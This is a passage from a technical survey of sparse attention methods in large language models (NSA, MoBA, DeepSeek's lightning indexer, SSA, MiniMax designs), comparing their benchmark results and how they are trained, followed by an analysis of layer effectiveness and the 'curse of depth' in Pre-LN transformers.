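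NSA has done worse at longer contexts. *Latent Sparse Attention* (2026) trained several designs on the same data and measured their loss at a context of 128,000 tokens. Full attention reached 1.085, NSA 1.117 and a plain sliding window 1.154, so NSA closed about half the gap between the sliding window and full attention. The paper's own sparse design matched full attention. Each sparse method attended to about 2,560 keys per query. With its original settings, NSA would attend to about 9,700 at the end of a text that long, so the comparison either gave NSA fewer keys than those settings would or left the compressed keys out of the count.

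NSA's speed depends heavily on its implementation. Its developers didn't release their code, and *Learning When to Attend* (2026) tested a public reimplementation. The reimplementation matched the perfect retrieval score but was slower than FlashAttention-2 in both the forward and backward passes. The paper doesn't treat this as contradicting the original timings. *FSA* (2025), which offers a different implementation, also points out that a large reduction in arithmetic may not save a proportional amount of time if the code uses the processor inefficiently.

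### MoBA and the problem of summarising a block

Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi assistant, published a simpler design at about the same time. In Mixture of Block Attention, which Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *MoBA*, introduced, a block's score is the dot product of the query with the average of the block's keys:

sᵢ = q · mean(Kᵢ)

In MoBA, each query attends to the k highest-scoring blocks, always including its own, with one softmax over all their tokens. MoBA has no compressed values, gates or new parameters, so a model can switch between it and full attention at any time. An NSA model can't do this. When *SSA* (2025) replaced all three of NSA's branches with full attention, perplexity rose to 191.3.

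Lu and colleagues trained five pairs of models, one in each pair with MoBA and the other with full attention, on 8,000-token texts. The models had 568 million to 2.1 billion parameters. Each MoBA query attended to three blocks of 512 tokens, and the loss stayed within about 0.001 of full attention at all five sizes, which is better evidence than a single pair would give. On 32,000-token texts, MoBA predicted the last tokens slightly worse than full attention at every size, but the gap narrowed as the models grew.

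A model with 1.5 billion parameters that used MoBA for 90 per cent of its training and then switched to full attention predicted tokens at every position about as well as one that used full attention throughout. A model that used only MoBA did worse towards the end of the text.

MoBA also had trouble in fine-tuning, where the loss is usually computed on the answer but not the prompt. Lu and colleagues suspect that too little gradient reaches the prompt when each answer token attends to only a few blocks. Using full attention in the last few layers reduced the fine-tuning loss considerably.

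The largest test in the MoBA paper used a version of Llama-3.1-8B adapted to contexts of a million tokens, with full attention in the last three of its 32 layers. This model scored 0.782 on RULER at 128,000 tokens, against 0.785 for a version with full attention in every layer. In the RULER test, MoBA was active only while the model read the prompt, and each query could attend to more than a third of the prompt. At a million tokens, MoBA computed attention over the prompt up to 6.5 times as fast as full attention.

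An average of keys is a poor summary if only one token in a block matters. Suppose one token in a 64-token block scores 8 and the rest score 0, while every token in a second block of the same size scores 1. Under full attention, the first block would get about 17 times as much weight as the second, because exp(8) is about 2,981. But the first block's average score is 0.125 and the second's is 1, so MoBA ranks the first block lower.

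Random variation makes this worse in larger blocks. In a block of B tokens, one token's advantage raises the average score by that advantage divided by B, while the noise in the average shrinks only by a factor of √B. If the other scores have a standard deviation of 1, the increase from an 8-point advantage equals the noise in a 64-token block but is only about a third of the noise in a 512-token block.

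Xiao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Mixture of Block Attention*, built a statistical model of MoBA and found that its performance depends on how reliably the block scores separate relevant blocks from irrelevant ones. They recommend smaller blocks and a short convolution that mixes each key with its neighbours, so that a relevant passage affects several keys. Models trained from scratch with these changes matched full attention. Lu and colleagues had also found that, with a quarter of the text selected, choosing 2 blocks out of 8 gave a loss about 0.01 higher than choosing from smaller blocks.

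### From 4,000 tokens to 32 million

Selecting a fixed number of blocks also keeps attention from dispersing, as a shortlist of documents does. In *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Hierarchical Sparse Attention Models*, Leng, Hu and colleagues (2025) used this approach to run small models on texts thousands of times longer than those in training.

Their models have about 240 million parameters. The lower layers attend only to a 512-token window. Halfway up, a small encoder reads each chunk of 64 tokens and produces new keys and values, together with a summary vector called a landmark. In the upper layers, each query compares itself with all the landmarks and retrieves the best eight chunks:

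o = w₁ · Attn(q, K₁, V₁) + … + w₈ · Attn(q, K₈, V₈)

Each chunk has its own softmax over 64 tokens, and a stick-breaking rule sets the chunks' weights. The highest-scoring chunk gets a share σ(s₁), where s₁ is its score and σ is the sigmoid function, the next gets a share σ(s₂) of what is left, and so on. Because these weights multiply the chunks' outputs, the scores of the selected chunks receive a gradient directly, whereas in NSA they receive one only through the compression branch.

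Leng and colleagues trained models on texts of about 4,000 tokens and tested them on three RULER tasks: finding one hidden item, finding two of six, and tracing a variable through assignments. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Model | 4,000 tokens | 128,000 | 1 million | 32 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete design | 87.9 | 85.7 | 85.8 | 79.8 |
| 64 chunks per query instead of 8 | 93.9 | 92.7 | 88.5 | 69.7 |
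| Trained on 8,000 tokens | 95.3 | 93.9 | 89.5 | 61.7 |
| No encoder, landmark token or bypass | 60.9 | 40.1 | 32.7 | 21.0 |
| Llama design with full attention and YaRN | 85.0 | 0 | not tested | not tested |

Ideally, a landmark score would be proportional to the block's total attention, the sum of exp(q · k) over its keys. A linear average approximates this sum poorly, and the encoder addresses that weakness. The bypass feeds retrieved information into the feed-forward layer without adding it to the residual stream, so the layer has to learn how to combine the two.

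At 32 million tokens, the model has to select the right chunk for a query from half a million. Dispersion can't weaken attention inside a chunk, but more landmarks compete as the input grows. In tests at 8 million tokens, most versions of the model still included the right chunk in the eight they selected. They answered less accurately when it ranked low, because the stick-breaking rule then gives it little weight.

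Retrieving 64 chunks helped on inputs of up to a million tokens but hurt at 32 million. Leng and colleagues conclude that strict selection during training teaches a model to rank chunks more sharply. They also conclude that longer training texts improve extrapolation, but their results support this only up to a million tokens. At 32 million, the model trained on 8,000-token texts was 18 points worse than the one trained on shorter texts.

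These are strong results for lookup, though the models were small and had been fine-tuned on the tasks. Tasks that depend on the whole text would be much harder with only eight chunks per token.

The same study tested a version of NSA, which averaged 12.8 per cent at 4,000 tokens and zero at 128,000. These results are hard to reconcile with the perfect retrieval in larger models. One likely reason is that this version summarised blocks by averaging, whereas the original uses a learned network. Because this version also failed at the training length, extrapolation alone can't explain the zero at 128,000.

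### Sparse attention in released models

By late 2026, several large open-weight models used sparse attention, and DeepSeek had gone furthest in training with it. Its V3.2 model uses a separate indexer to score the earlier tokens and selects 2,048 of them for each query, according to *Layerwise Repacking* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2026).

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models that accept a million tokens and combine compression, selection and a window in a new way. After the first two layers, the models alternate between two kinds of attention. The first merges every 4 tokens into one cache entry and selects the best 512 entries in the smaller model, Flash, or 1,024 in the larger one, Pro. The second merges every 128 tokens into one entry and attends to all the entries, about 8,200 for a million tokens. Both also attend to the last 128 tokens uncompressed. Unlike NSA, this design shrinks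 the cache. At a million tokens, it is about 2 per cent of the size of the cache in a common grouped-query design.

DeepSeek trained V4 Flash with full attention for the first trillion of its 32 trillion training tokens, and V4 Pro with full attention for longer. It introduced sparse attention when the training texts reached 64,000 tokens and used it for the rest of training.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) dropped the dense phase. DeepSeek trained the model, which has 552 billion parameters in its main network, on 45 trillion tokens, using sparse attention from the start on sequences of 64,000 tokens. Before fine-tuning, its knowledge, reasoning and coding were comparable to those of V4-Pro, which has about three times as many parameters. Extending the context from 4,000 to a million tokens raises the computation per generated token by only a quarter. This shows that a large, capable model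 can learn without ever using full attention over long texts. It doesn't show how sparse attention affects quality, because the data and much of the architecture also changed and there was no otherwise identical model with full attention to compare it with.

MiniMax, another Chinese developer, combined full attention with linear attention in its Text-01 model. Linear attention replaces the growing cache with a running state of fixed size. The later M2, which has 229.9 billion parameters according to Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, returned to full attention in every layer. MiniMax (2025) explains in *Why Did MiniMax M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* that the mixed design had looked as good as full attention on the benchmarks of the time, but at larger scale it was clearly worse at multi-step reasoning. MiniMax could repair this weakness, but couldn't be sure that its tests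 would reveal others. The software for efficient attention was also less mature, for example in reusing the cache between requests.

MiniMax had also tried further training a full-attention model to use a mixture of full and sliding-window attention. Performance fell noticeably as the context grew. The company argued that retrieval heads and similar long-range patterns form early in pretraining, and that later training can hardly change them. This supports training with sparse attention from the start, at least for fixed windows.

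MiniMax's next model, M3, uses sparse attention that selects 16 blocks of 128 tokens. A lightweight scoring head rates every token, and a block's score is the highest rating in it, which avoids the problem with averages. Before the release, MiniMax trained a model with 109 billion parameters from scratch on 3 trillion tokens, using full attention only in the first few iterations. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* reports that this model performed on par with a grouped-query model on downstream benchmarks. At a million tokens, it processed prompts 14.2 times as fast and generated text 7.6 times as fast.

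The same paper reports an almost lossless conversion of models already trained with full attention, which the earlier experiment with windows hadn't achieved. A likely reason is that a window cuts retrieval heads off from distant text, while selection by content lets them attend to relevant blocks anywhere in the input. Native training may therefore matter less for designs that select by content than Yuan and colleagues expected.

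## Training a model to choose which tokens to read

A model that selects tokens by content has to learn which ones to select, but it can't learn this directly from the ordinary training loss. Choosing the top k tokens is a discrete step, so a small change in the scores usually leaves the same tokens selected. The loss then doesn't change, and its gradient with respect to those scores is zero. The tokens left out also get no gradient from that query. Developers have worked around this by letting the scores affect the layer's output, by training a small scorer to imitate full attention, and by mixing sparse and full attention during training.

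### A row of five tokens

Suppose a small selector scores five tokens, and the query then attends only to the best two.

| Token | Selector score | Attention score | Weight, full attention | Weight, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.73 |
| B | 1.2 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| C | 1.1 | 3 | 0.73 | 0 |
| D | 0.4 | 1 | 0.10 | 0 |
| E | 0.1 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |

The selector leaves out token C, which would get most of the weight under full attention. Raising C's selector score from 1.1 to 1.19 changes nothing. Just above 1.2, C replaces B, and C's attention weight jumps from 0 to 0.88. The loss changes suddenly at that point but is flat on both sides of it. The gradient with respect to C's score is therefore zero, so gradient descent can't raise the score by the roughly 0.1 points needed to select C.

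C's key and value get no gradient from this query either, though under full attention C's value would have received the largest gradient in the row. If the layer dropped the separate selector and kept the two tokens with the highest attention scores, those two scores would get a gradient through softmax, but the scores below the cutoff still wouldn't. The layer would also have to compute every attention score before it could skip any tokens.

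### Scores that also affect the output

NSA reuses the weights of its compression branch as selection scores, so the loss trains those scores through the branch's output. *DashAttention* (Huang, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) connects the selector to the loss more directly by putting the selector's weights into the attention formula.

Their layer divides the text into chunks of 64 tokens and summarises each chunk's keys with a learned query. This query starts at zero, which makes the summary a plain average at first. The layer then applies alpha-entmax to the chunk scores. Chunks with a weight of exactly zero drop out, so the number of selected chunks varies from query to query. Leaving aside the unfinished chunk around the current token, a token with attention score s in a chunk with weight w gets a final weight proportional to

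w^(1/σ) · exp(s)

where σ is a constant that controls how strongly the chunk's weight counts. Because w multiplies the token's weight, the loss gradient passes through it to the chunk's score and summary. As with single tokens under alpha-entmax, a chunk gets no gradient at zero weight but enters smoothly once it crosses the threshold.

Huang and colleagues converted models trained with full attention by training them further on 16,000-token texts. The table gives scores for the largest model, which has 8 billion parameters, when the sparse methods skipped about three quarters of the chunks. HELMET is another collection of long-context tasks.

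| Method | RULER | Hardest multi-key retrieval task in RULER | HELMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 85.3 | 96 | 47.7 |
| DashAttention | 83.6 | 86 | 46.9 |
| InfLLM-V2 | 78.9 | 52 | 45.9 |
| NSA | 55.0 | 12 | 35.8 |

InfLLM-V2 averages the keys in each chunk and selects a fixed number of chunks. DashAttention summarizes chunks differently, selects a variable number of them and has a different gradient path, so the gradient may account for only part of the gain. The low NSA scores are weak evidence of how NSA would perform if trained from the start, because its compression network was added to models that were already pretrained, which Huang and colleagues describe as hard.

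The layer still has to compare each query with every chunk summary. At about 90 per cent sparsity, the HELMET score fell to 39.4, about 9 points above InfLLM-V2 but 8 below full attention.

### A small scorer that imitates full attention

The selector can also be trained with its own loss, which rewards it for giving high scores to the tokens that full attention would weight heavily. SeerAttention, by Gao and colleagues (2025), is an early example that selects blocks of tokens and uses full attention as a fixed teacher. *SSA* notes that matching attention weights directly requires the whole matrix of weights, which efficient software such as FlashAttention-2 avoids storing. For 8,192 tokens, that is about 34 million weights per head.

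DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA) applies the same idea to single tokens. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes its scorer, the lightning indexer, which gives an earlier token s this score for a query token t:

I(t, s) = w₁ · ReLU(q₁ · kₛ) + … + w_H · ReLU(q_H · kₛ)

Each of the H indexer heads has its own small query and a weight w, both computed from token t. All the indexer heads share one key for token s. The layer selects the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores, and all its attention heads attend only to those tokens. At the end of a 128,000-token text, these tokens make up 1.6 per cent of the context.

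To train the indexer, DeepSeek first builds a target distribution p for each query by adding up the attention weights of all heads and rescaling the sums to total 1. Applying softmax to the index scores gives a second distribution, q. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them:

D(p ‖ q) = p₁ ln(p₁/q₁) + … + pₜ ln(pₜ/qₜ)

This is zero when the two distributions are equal, and its gradient with respect to a token's index score is q − p. In the five-token row, with a single head, the selector's softmax gives C a weight of 0.18, so the gradient for C's score is 0.18 − 0.73 = −0.55. The gradient for B's score is 0.20 − 0.04 = 0.17 (computed from unrounded values). One gradient step with a learning rate of 0.2, applied directly to the scores, would raise C to 1.21 and lower B to 1.17, which would put C among the top two.

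DeepSeek started from V3.1-Terminus, a finished full-attention model, and trained in two stages.

| | Dense warm-up | Sparse stage |
|---|---|---|
| Attention in the main model | Full | 2,048 tokens per query |
| Parameters trained | Indexer only | All |
| Tokens covered by the KL loss | All earlier tokens | Selected tokens only |
| Steps | 1,000 | 15,000 |
| 128,000-token sequences per step | 16 | 480 |
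| Total training tokens | 2.1 billion | 943.7 billion |
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.0000073 |

The indexer's input is detached from the computation graph, so the indexer's loss sends no gradient back into the main model. During the sparse stage, the KL loss trains only the indexer and the next-token loss trains only the main model.

The warm-up uses just 0.2 per cent of the tokens, but the indexer would learn poorly without it, because the KL loss in the sparse stage can't directly correct an omission. In the five-token row, that loss would compare only A and B. Attention gives A 0.73 of the weight shared by those two, and the selector gives it 0.69, so training would adjust their scores slightly without directly changing C's. C could be selected again only if training on other queries changed the indexer's shared parameters.

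The indexer selects enough tokens to include those that get substantial attention from only one head, even though its target adds up all the heads. At most 2,048 tokens can have a target above 1/2,049, so an indexer that matched the target perfectly would always select them. In a layer with 100 heads, 5 per cent of a single head's attention is enough to put a token above that level. A real indexer is imperfect, and the KL loss hardly depends on the order of tokens near the cutoff because their targets are so small. For the same reason, swapping two of these tokens usually makes little difference to the output.

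Other developers use nearly the same recipe. *LatentIndex* (2026) applies it to the smaller DeepSeek-V2-Lite, first warming up the scorer while the model is frozen, then training with sparse attention to 2,048 selected tokens. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* also detaches the scorer and warms it up, but each group of heads that shares keys and values selects its own blocks and has its own target. MiniMax always includes the block around the current token so that the scorer can't leave out that token's immediate neighbours.

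DeepSeek compared the experimental version of V3.2 with V3.1-Terminus and found no substantial loss on short or long tasks. Users' ratings in ChatbotArena, where people compare anonymous answers, were also close. On AA-LCR, an independent test of reasoning over long texts, the sparse model scored four points higher. The two models had the same post-training, but the sparse one had also trained on about 944 billion additional tokens, which could hide a small loss in quality from sparsity. The comparison still shows that a large model can switch to learned selection late in training and remain about as good.

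Imitation has other drawbacks. The warm-up needs full attention on long texts, which *Position-Skipped Distillation of Sparse-Attention Indexers* (2026) tries to avoid by training the indexer on short sequences for use on long ones. The indexer also compares every query with every earlier token, so its computation grows quadratically with the length of the text, though each comparison takes little computation. Finally, the indexer is trained to match the model's existing attention, even when that attention doesn't serve the prediction well.

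Sharing selections between layers reduces the quadratic part of the computation. According to *LongStraw* (2026), only 21 of the 78 layers in GLM-5.2, an open model that uses DSA, compute their own selection, and the other 57 reuse one from a nearby layer. *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) reports that GLM-5's RULER score didn't fall when only an eighth of the layers had indexers. When only a sixteenth had them, the score fell by 61.3 points, but further distillation of the indexers reduced the drop to 7.4 points. Poor selection can evidently sharply lower a model's score even when the rest of the model is unchanged.

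### Training with sparse and full attention together

Sparse Sparse Attention, the training method proposed in *SSA*, uses full attention throughout training and has no separate scorer. It selects blocks as MoBA does, by comparing the query with the average key of each block. At every training step, the whole model uses either sparse or full attention, with equal probability. Each layer also computes the other kind of attention, but only to compare the two outputs. The complete objective is

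L = L_pred + α · (‖h_full − sg(h_sparse)‖ + ‖h_sparse − sg(h_full)‖)

Here L_pred is the usual prediction loss under the chosen kind of attention, and h_full and h_sparse are a layer's outputs under full and sparse attention. The bracket is averaged over layers. The operator sg (stop-gradient) treats its argument as a constant. The first term in the bracket therefore moves the full output towards the sparse one, which encourages full attention to concentrate on the selected blocks. The second term keeps the sparse output close to the full one. The experiments use a smoothed version of these distances and set α to 10.

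The motivation is a bound on the error caused by dropping tokens. Let δ be the share of full attention that falls on the dropped tokens. The selected tokens keep their weights relative to one another, so the full output is a mixture:

h_full = (1 − δ) · h_sparse + δ · h_dropped

where h_dropped is the weighted average of the dropped values. Subtracting h_sparse from both sides gives

‖h_full − h_sparse‖ ≤ δ · (longest dropped value + ‖h_sparse‖)

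In the five-token row, selecting A and B gives δ = 0.87, and selecting A and C gives 0.17. If no value vector is longer than R, the error is at most 2δR. This is twice the bound Zhu and colleagues proved, because here the remaining weights are scaled up to total 1. The bound applies to each layer separately, so it doesn't cover how errors build up across layers.

The main experiment trained models with a billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, in texts of up to 8,000 tokens. The sparse methods selected 16 blocks of 16 tokens, and NSA also used its compression and window branches. The table compares the trained models' results with full attention and with 256 selected tokens per query. The reasoning score averages four short commonsense tests. The models were trained further on 32,000-token texts before being tested on LongBench.

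| Trained with | Reasoning, full | Reasoning, 256 tokens | LongBench, full | LongBench, 256 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 60.0 | 59.6 | 19.0 | 15.0 |
| MoBA | 58.9 | 58.7 | 14.5 | 17.2 |
| NSA | not tested | 59.5 | not tested | 17.5 |
| SSA | 60.4 | 60.3 | 19.6 | 18.3 |

SSA did best in all four columns. Its lead in reasoning is small, however, and each method had only one trained model, with repeated runs varying only the test examples. The LongBench gap between SSA and full-attention training is more convincing when both models use sparse attention, with SSA scoring 18.3 and the full-attention-trained model 15.0.

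Retrieval was much harder. When run with full attention, the SSA model found a hidden item in a 32,000-token text in 71 per cent of cases, compared with 93 per cent for the model trained with full attention and 1 per cent for MoBA. With 256 selected tokens, no method exceeded 5 per cent at that length, and with 1,024 the best was MoBA at 9 per cent. SSA's alignment loss can make attention more concentrated, but it can't help a query find the relevant block if that block's average key is uninformative.

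SSA also doesn't save compute during training. Pretraining with the 256-token setting took 1,008 GPU-hours, compared with 856 for MoBA and 792 for full attention. The speedup comes only after training, when sparse attention with 1,024 tokens processed a 128,000-token input about twice as fast as full attention.

### Sinks and longer texts

The first version of *SSA*, from 2025, reported that sparse training helps models handle texts longer than those in training, and attributed this to less attention on sinks. In the revised version, which ICML accepted in 2026, all the models have gates that reduce sinks, and the paper attributes the remaining differences to position encoding instead.

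Some pairs of dimensions in RoPE rotate so slowly that they don't complete a circle within 8,000 tokens. In a 32,000-token text they do, so a distant token can look like a nearby one. Stretching the slow rotations fourfold prevents this but distorts the positions the model learned. Sparse attention is less affected by the distortion because it reads fewer tokens, most of them nearby.

Sparse training alone doesn't guarantee better extrapolation, though. In tests with stretched rotations, full attention and no further training, the model trained with SSA found 83 per cent of hidden items at 16,000 tokens, compared with 48 per cent for the model trained with full attention and 2 per cent for the one trained with MoBA. At 32,000 tokens, the SSA and full-attention models both found 35 per cent.

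The revised paper also reports entropy at different lengths. The values are presumably in bits, since one exceeds ln n, the maximum possible in nats. Converted to numbers of tokens, they show attention spreading in all three models.

| Trained with | Equivalent tokens at 4,000 | Equivalent tokens at 32,000 | Mass in selected blocks, 4,000 to 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 470 | 1,200 | 61% to 51% |
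| MoBA | 520 | 2,500 | 61% to 42% |
| SSA | 200 | 360 | 78% to 71% |

SSA's attention spread the least, but as the context grew, the number of attended tokens still rose while their share of the context fell. The MoBA model, trained only with sparse attention, had the most widely spread attention of the three when run with full attention.

### Whether missing gradients do harm

The first version of *SSA* explained this by saying that the model never learns to suppress tokens excluded during sparse training. The revised version claims only that a dropped key gets no gradient from the query and "is not learned at this step". It treats the loss of competition between tokens as a separate problem. Raising one token's weight under full attention lowers all the others, so training can push irrelevant tokens down. A token dropped by sparse attention takes no part in this competition, and its score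 can stay too high.

The narrower claim is easier to defend, because a token that one query skips can still receive gradient from others. In DSA, the average token in a 128,000-token text is selected by about 2,030 queries in every layer, though some tokens are selected by nearly every query and others by few. In NSA, the compression branch sends some gradient to every complete frame of the text, although the tokens in a frame share it.

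The amount of missing gradient also depends on how well the selector chooses tokens. Value gradients scale with attention weight, so the dropped values would have received a share δ of the total. If the selector keeps 99 per cent of the attention mass, little gradient is missing. In the five-token row, the selector drops 87 per cent of the mass, and the gradient that would have mattered most is missing.

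The effect of losing competition between tokens during sparse-attention training should show up when the model later reads more tokens. The *SSA* experiments tested this by training a model with 256 selected tokens and then changing that number. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text.

| Tokens per query | Full-attention training | MoBA | SSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 17.05 | 16.54 | 15.96 |
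| 512 | 16.09 | 16.36 | 15.62 |
| 1,024 | 15.53 | 16.41 | 15.44 |
| 4,096 | 15.15 | 16.59 | 15.26 |
| All | 15.13 | 16.68 | 15.28 |

Beyond 512 tokens, extra context made the MoBA model worse, as we would expect if it had never learned to ignore irrelevant tokens. This is the best evidence of harm, but the model was running in a way it wasn't trained for. In normal use, the same selector would exclude most of those tokens.

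An ablation with smaller, 300-million-parameter models makes it less likely that missing gradients explain MoBA's weaker results in normal use. When the model alternated between sparse and full attention without the alignment terms, every token got a gradient at about half the steps. Perplexity with sparse attention was still almost the same as MoBA's (24.48 against 24.51), and the reasoning score was slightly lower (48.4 against 48.8). Supplying the missing gradients wasn't enough by itself. The paper suggests that the two kinds of attention favour different parameters, so switching abruptly between them may cancel the benefit of fuller gradients. Adding the alignment terms improved perplexity to 24.20 and the reasoning score to 49.7, but training failed when only one direction of the alignment was used.

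After sparse training, DashAttention's 8-billion-parameter model scored 86.7 on RULER when it ran with full attention, slightly better than the 85.3 of the model trained with full attention throughout. But both it and DeepSeek-V3.2 had trained with full attention before the conversion, so they had presumably already learned to suppress irrelevant tokens. Sparse training seems most likely to do harm when a model never trains with full attention, has a strict token budget and selects its tokens with a crude rule such as an average key. Large models with better selectors, including MiniMax's 109-billion-parameter test model, have matched full attention after almost entirely sparse training. These results show that the effect on benchmarks is small, but the models may still lack something that the benchmarks don't measure.

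### Selection during reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers, and training makes those with high rewards more likely. The method DeepSeek uses multiplies each update by the ratio of a token's probability under the current model to its probability when the model generated it. Labs usually generate answers with one program and train with another. If rounding differences lead the two programs to select different tokens to read, the ratio can differ from 1 even when the model's parameters haven't changed. Most of these swaps involve tokens with tiny attention weights, but swapping B for C in the five-token row would move 88 per cent of the attention.

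DeepSeek kept sparse attention on during this training, which ran for thousands of steps. *DeepSeek-V3.2* lists several measures that keep it stable. Training reuses the experts that processed each token during generation, which DeepSeek found crucial for mixture-of-experts models, and the same limits on which output tokens the model could choose. DeepSeek also ignores low-reward answers whose probabilities have drifted too far. None of the listed measures reuses the indexer's selection from generation. Differences in selection between generation and training may therefore have been harmless, or ignoring the drifted answers may have kept them from destabilizing training.

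*LongStraw*, which runs reinforcement learning on contexts of more than 2 million tokens, is stricter about the selection. It says the 2,048 chosen positions "define the operator", so recomputing an answer faithfully requires ranking the whole context, even when the context is split across several processors. GLM-5.2 has 21 layers that select positions, so storing the choices instead, at four bytes per position, would take about 172 kilobytes of memory per generated token, or 5.5 gigabytes for an answer of 32,000 tokens.

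Experiments with compressed caches show that sparse attention can either destabilise reinforcement learning or work well with it. According to *Sparse-RL* (2026), catastrophic collapse is common when training uses sparse generation without a correction. Its corrected method avoided collapse with Qwen2.5-7B. In *G-KV* (2025), a model trained under a sparse attention mask solved more validation problems on the first attempt than one trained with full attention. Both methods shrink the cache by discarding entries, so these results are only indirect evidence about a learned indexer, which can skip a token for one query and select it for the next.

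## How much of its depth a language model uses

The later layers of a large language model usually change its output much less than the earlier ones, and removing one often does little harm. In *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) traced this pattern to Pre-LN, which applies normalisation before each block. Pre-LN models still improve as they get deeper, though, and late layers that appear useless in tests can have effects that those tests don't measure.

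### Removing one layer at a time

Sun, Song and colleagues removed single layers from Qwen3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek models and, without retraining them, tested them on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects. Removing an early layer lowered the score sharply. Removing a deeper layer, particularly one beyond the 18th, usually made little difference. BERT-Large, an older Post-LN model, showed the opposite pattern.

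They then trained two models with 130 million parameters that differed only in their normalisation, and the same reversal appeared. This is good evidence that Pre-LN weakens late layers. But the Post-LN model, despite its stronger late layers, performed slightly worse, with a perplexity of 26.95 compared with 26.73 for Pre-LN. From 250 million parameters upwards, Post-LN failed to train.

Sun, Song and colleagues also measured angular distance, which is the angle between a token's vector at two layers, divided by 180 degrees. In Qwen3-8B, nearly half of the layers were less than 0.2 from the layer before. But a distance of 0.2 is 36 degrees, and an update at a right angle to the vector has to be 73 per cent as long as the vector to turn it that far. Llama-2-13B is more convincing evidence that some layers barely turn the vector, because the distance there approached zero over the last third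 of the network.

### Why later updates count for less

If a block adds an update whose entries have variance 1 and are unrelated to the stream, the update's effect depends on how large the stream already is.

| | Stream variance 1 | Stream variance 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Update's length relative to the stream | 1 | 0.1 |
| Variance after the update | 2 | 101 |
| Update's share of that variance | 50% | 1% |
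| Angle by which the stream turns | 45° | 5.7° |

The update is the same size in both cases, but the next block normalises the stream before using it. The update therefore makes up half of the variance in that block's input in the first case and 1 per cent in the second.

The block's Jacobian approaches the identity for the same reason. Normalisation divides any small change in the stream by the stream's standard deviation σ, which is 1 in the first case and 10 in the second. If the block's output changes by 0.5 per unit change in its normalised input, the block's term in the Jacobian is 0.5 in the first case and 0.05 in the second.

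The faster the variance grows, the sooner later updates become this weak. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives the simplest calculation. If every block adds an independent update of length 1, the squared length of the stream after L updates is L on average, so the next block would need an output of length √L to match the stream's length. The variance then grows linearly, so it takes 100 updates to grow by a factor of 100.

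Sun, Song and colleagues place the growth between linear and exponential in the number of layers. They bound the gradient through the whole network by a product over layers:

‖∂y_L/∂x₁‖ ≤ (1 + A/σ₁ + B/σ₁²) · (1 + A/σ₂ + B/σ₂²) · …

where A and B are constants. If σ grows exponentially, the product stays below a fixed limit however many layers the model has, so the factors for late layers must be very close to 1. But the recursion behind their theorem gives slower growth. Leaving out constants, it multiplies the variance by 1 + 1/σ in every layer, which adds about half a unit to the standard deviation each time, so the variance grows as the square of the depth. The theory therefore supports a gradual weakening of the layers better than a depth beyond which they do nothing.

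Trained models can have much more variance than independent unit updates would produce. The last layer of a 16-layer model trained by Muhtar and colleagues reached a variance of about 3,000. They found that the variance of each block's own output grew only moderately with depth, and faster for feed-forward blocks than for attention blocks. Updates that point in similar directions could explain part of the excess, since n unit updates produce a variance of n² if they are identical and n if they are independent. A few extreme entries are a less likely explanation, because outliers were more common in early layers than in late ones.

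### Three measures of layer effectiveness

Muhtar and colleagues use three scores to measure how much a model relies on its layers. A higher score on any of them means the model uses its depth better, but all three can make a layer look less important than it is.

**The causal score** measures how much later layers depend on a given layer. Let Δ be what layer ℓ normally adds to the stream, and Δ′ what it adds when the model skips an earlier layer s. The effect of s on ℓ is

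C(s, ℓ) = ‖Δ − Δ′‖ / ‖Δ‖

The score averages this over pairs of layers and divides the result by √N, where N is the number of layers. It does not count a layer whose output goes straight into the prediction without affecting the layers in between. The division also lowers the scores of deeper models. A 32-layer model scores 39 per cent lower than a 12-layer model even if the average effect of a layer is the same in both.

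**The permutation score** measures how much the order of the layers matters. It is the change in loss from swapping two layers, divided by the original loss and averaged over all pairs of layers. Two layers can be interchangeable and still both be necessary. The score also depends on the number of layers. Swaps involving the first layer make up one sixth of the pairs in a 12-layer model but one sixteenth in a 32-layer model. If only those swaps raised the loss, and by the same proportion in both models, the 32-layer model's score would be less than half the 12-layer model's.

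In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) found this problem in models they trained by repeatedly inserting copies of middle layers. These grown models relied on their late layers more than ordinary models did. Yet swapping blocks of up to four consecutive middle layers reduced their accuracy only slightly, while the same swaps quickly damaged an ordinary model. Reversing the order of four layers hurt the grown model much more than swapping blocks did, so the order within a block still mattered.

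**The usefulness score** is the share of a model's layers that count as effective. A layer is effective if replacing it alone with the linear map that best approximates it raises the loss by more than 10 per cent. A layer that does necessary but nearly linear work therefore counts as ineffective. Two layers that can stand in for each other also count as ineffective, because the test never replaces both at once.

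The 10 per cent threshold is also high. A perplexity of 13.47 corresponds to a loss of 2.60, and a loss 10 per cent higher corresponds to a perplexity of 17.5. A layer would therefore count as ineffective even if replacing it raised perplexity from 13.5 to 17, which most developers would consider a serious drop in performance.

### From 12 to 32 layers

Muhtar and colleagues trained four models with the same width and different depths. They trained each on 10 billion tokens in sequences of 1,024, with the best of five learning rates. The last two columns give the percentage accuracy on science questions and on choosing a plausible ending for a short text.

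| Layers | Parameters | Effective layers | Share | Perplexity | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.9 billion | 12 | 100% | 13.72 | 30.9 | 47.2 |
| 16 | 1.2 billion | 13 | 81% | 13.65 | 31.7 | 47.2 |
| 24 | 1.7 billion | 15 | 63% | 13.53 | 32.6 | 47.5 |
| 32 | 2.3 billion | 18 | 56% | 13.47 | 34.2 | 48.6 |

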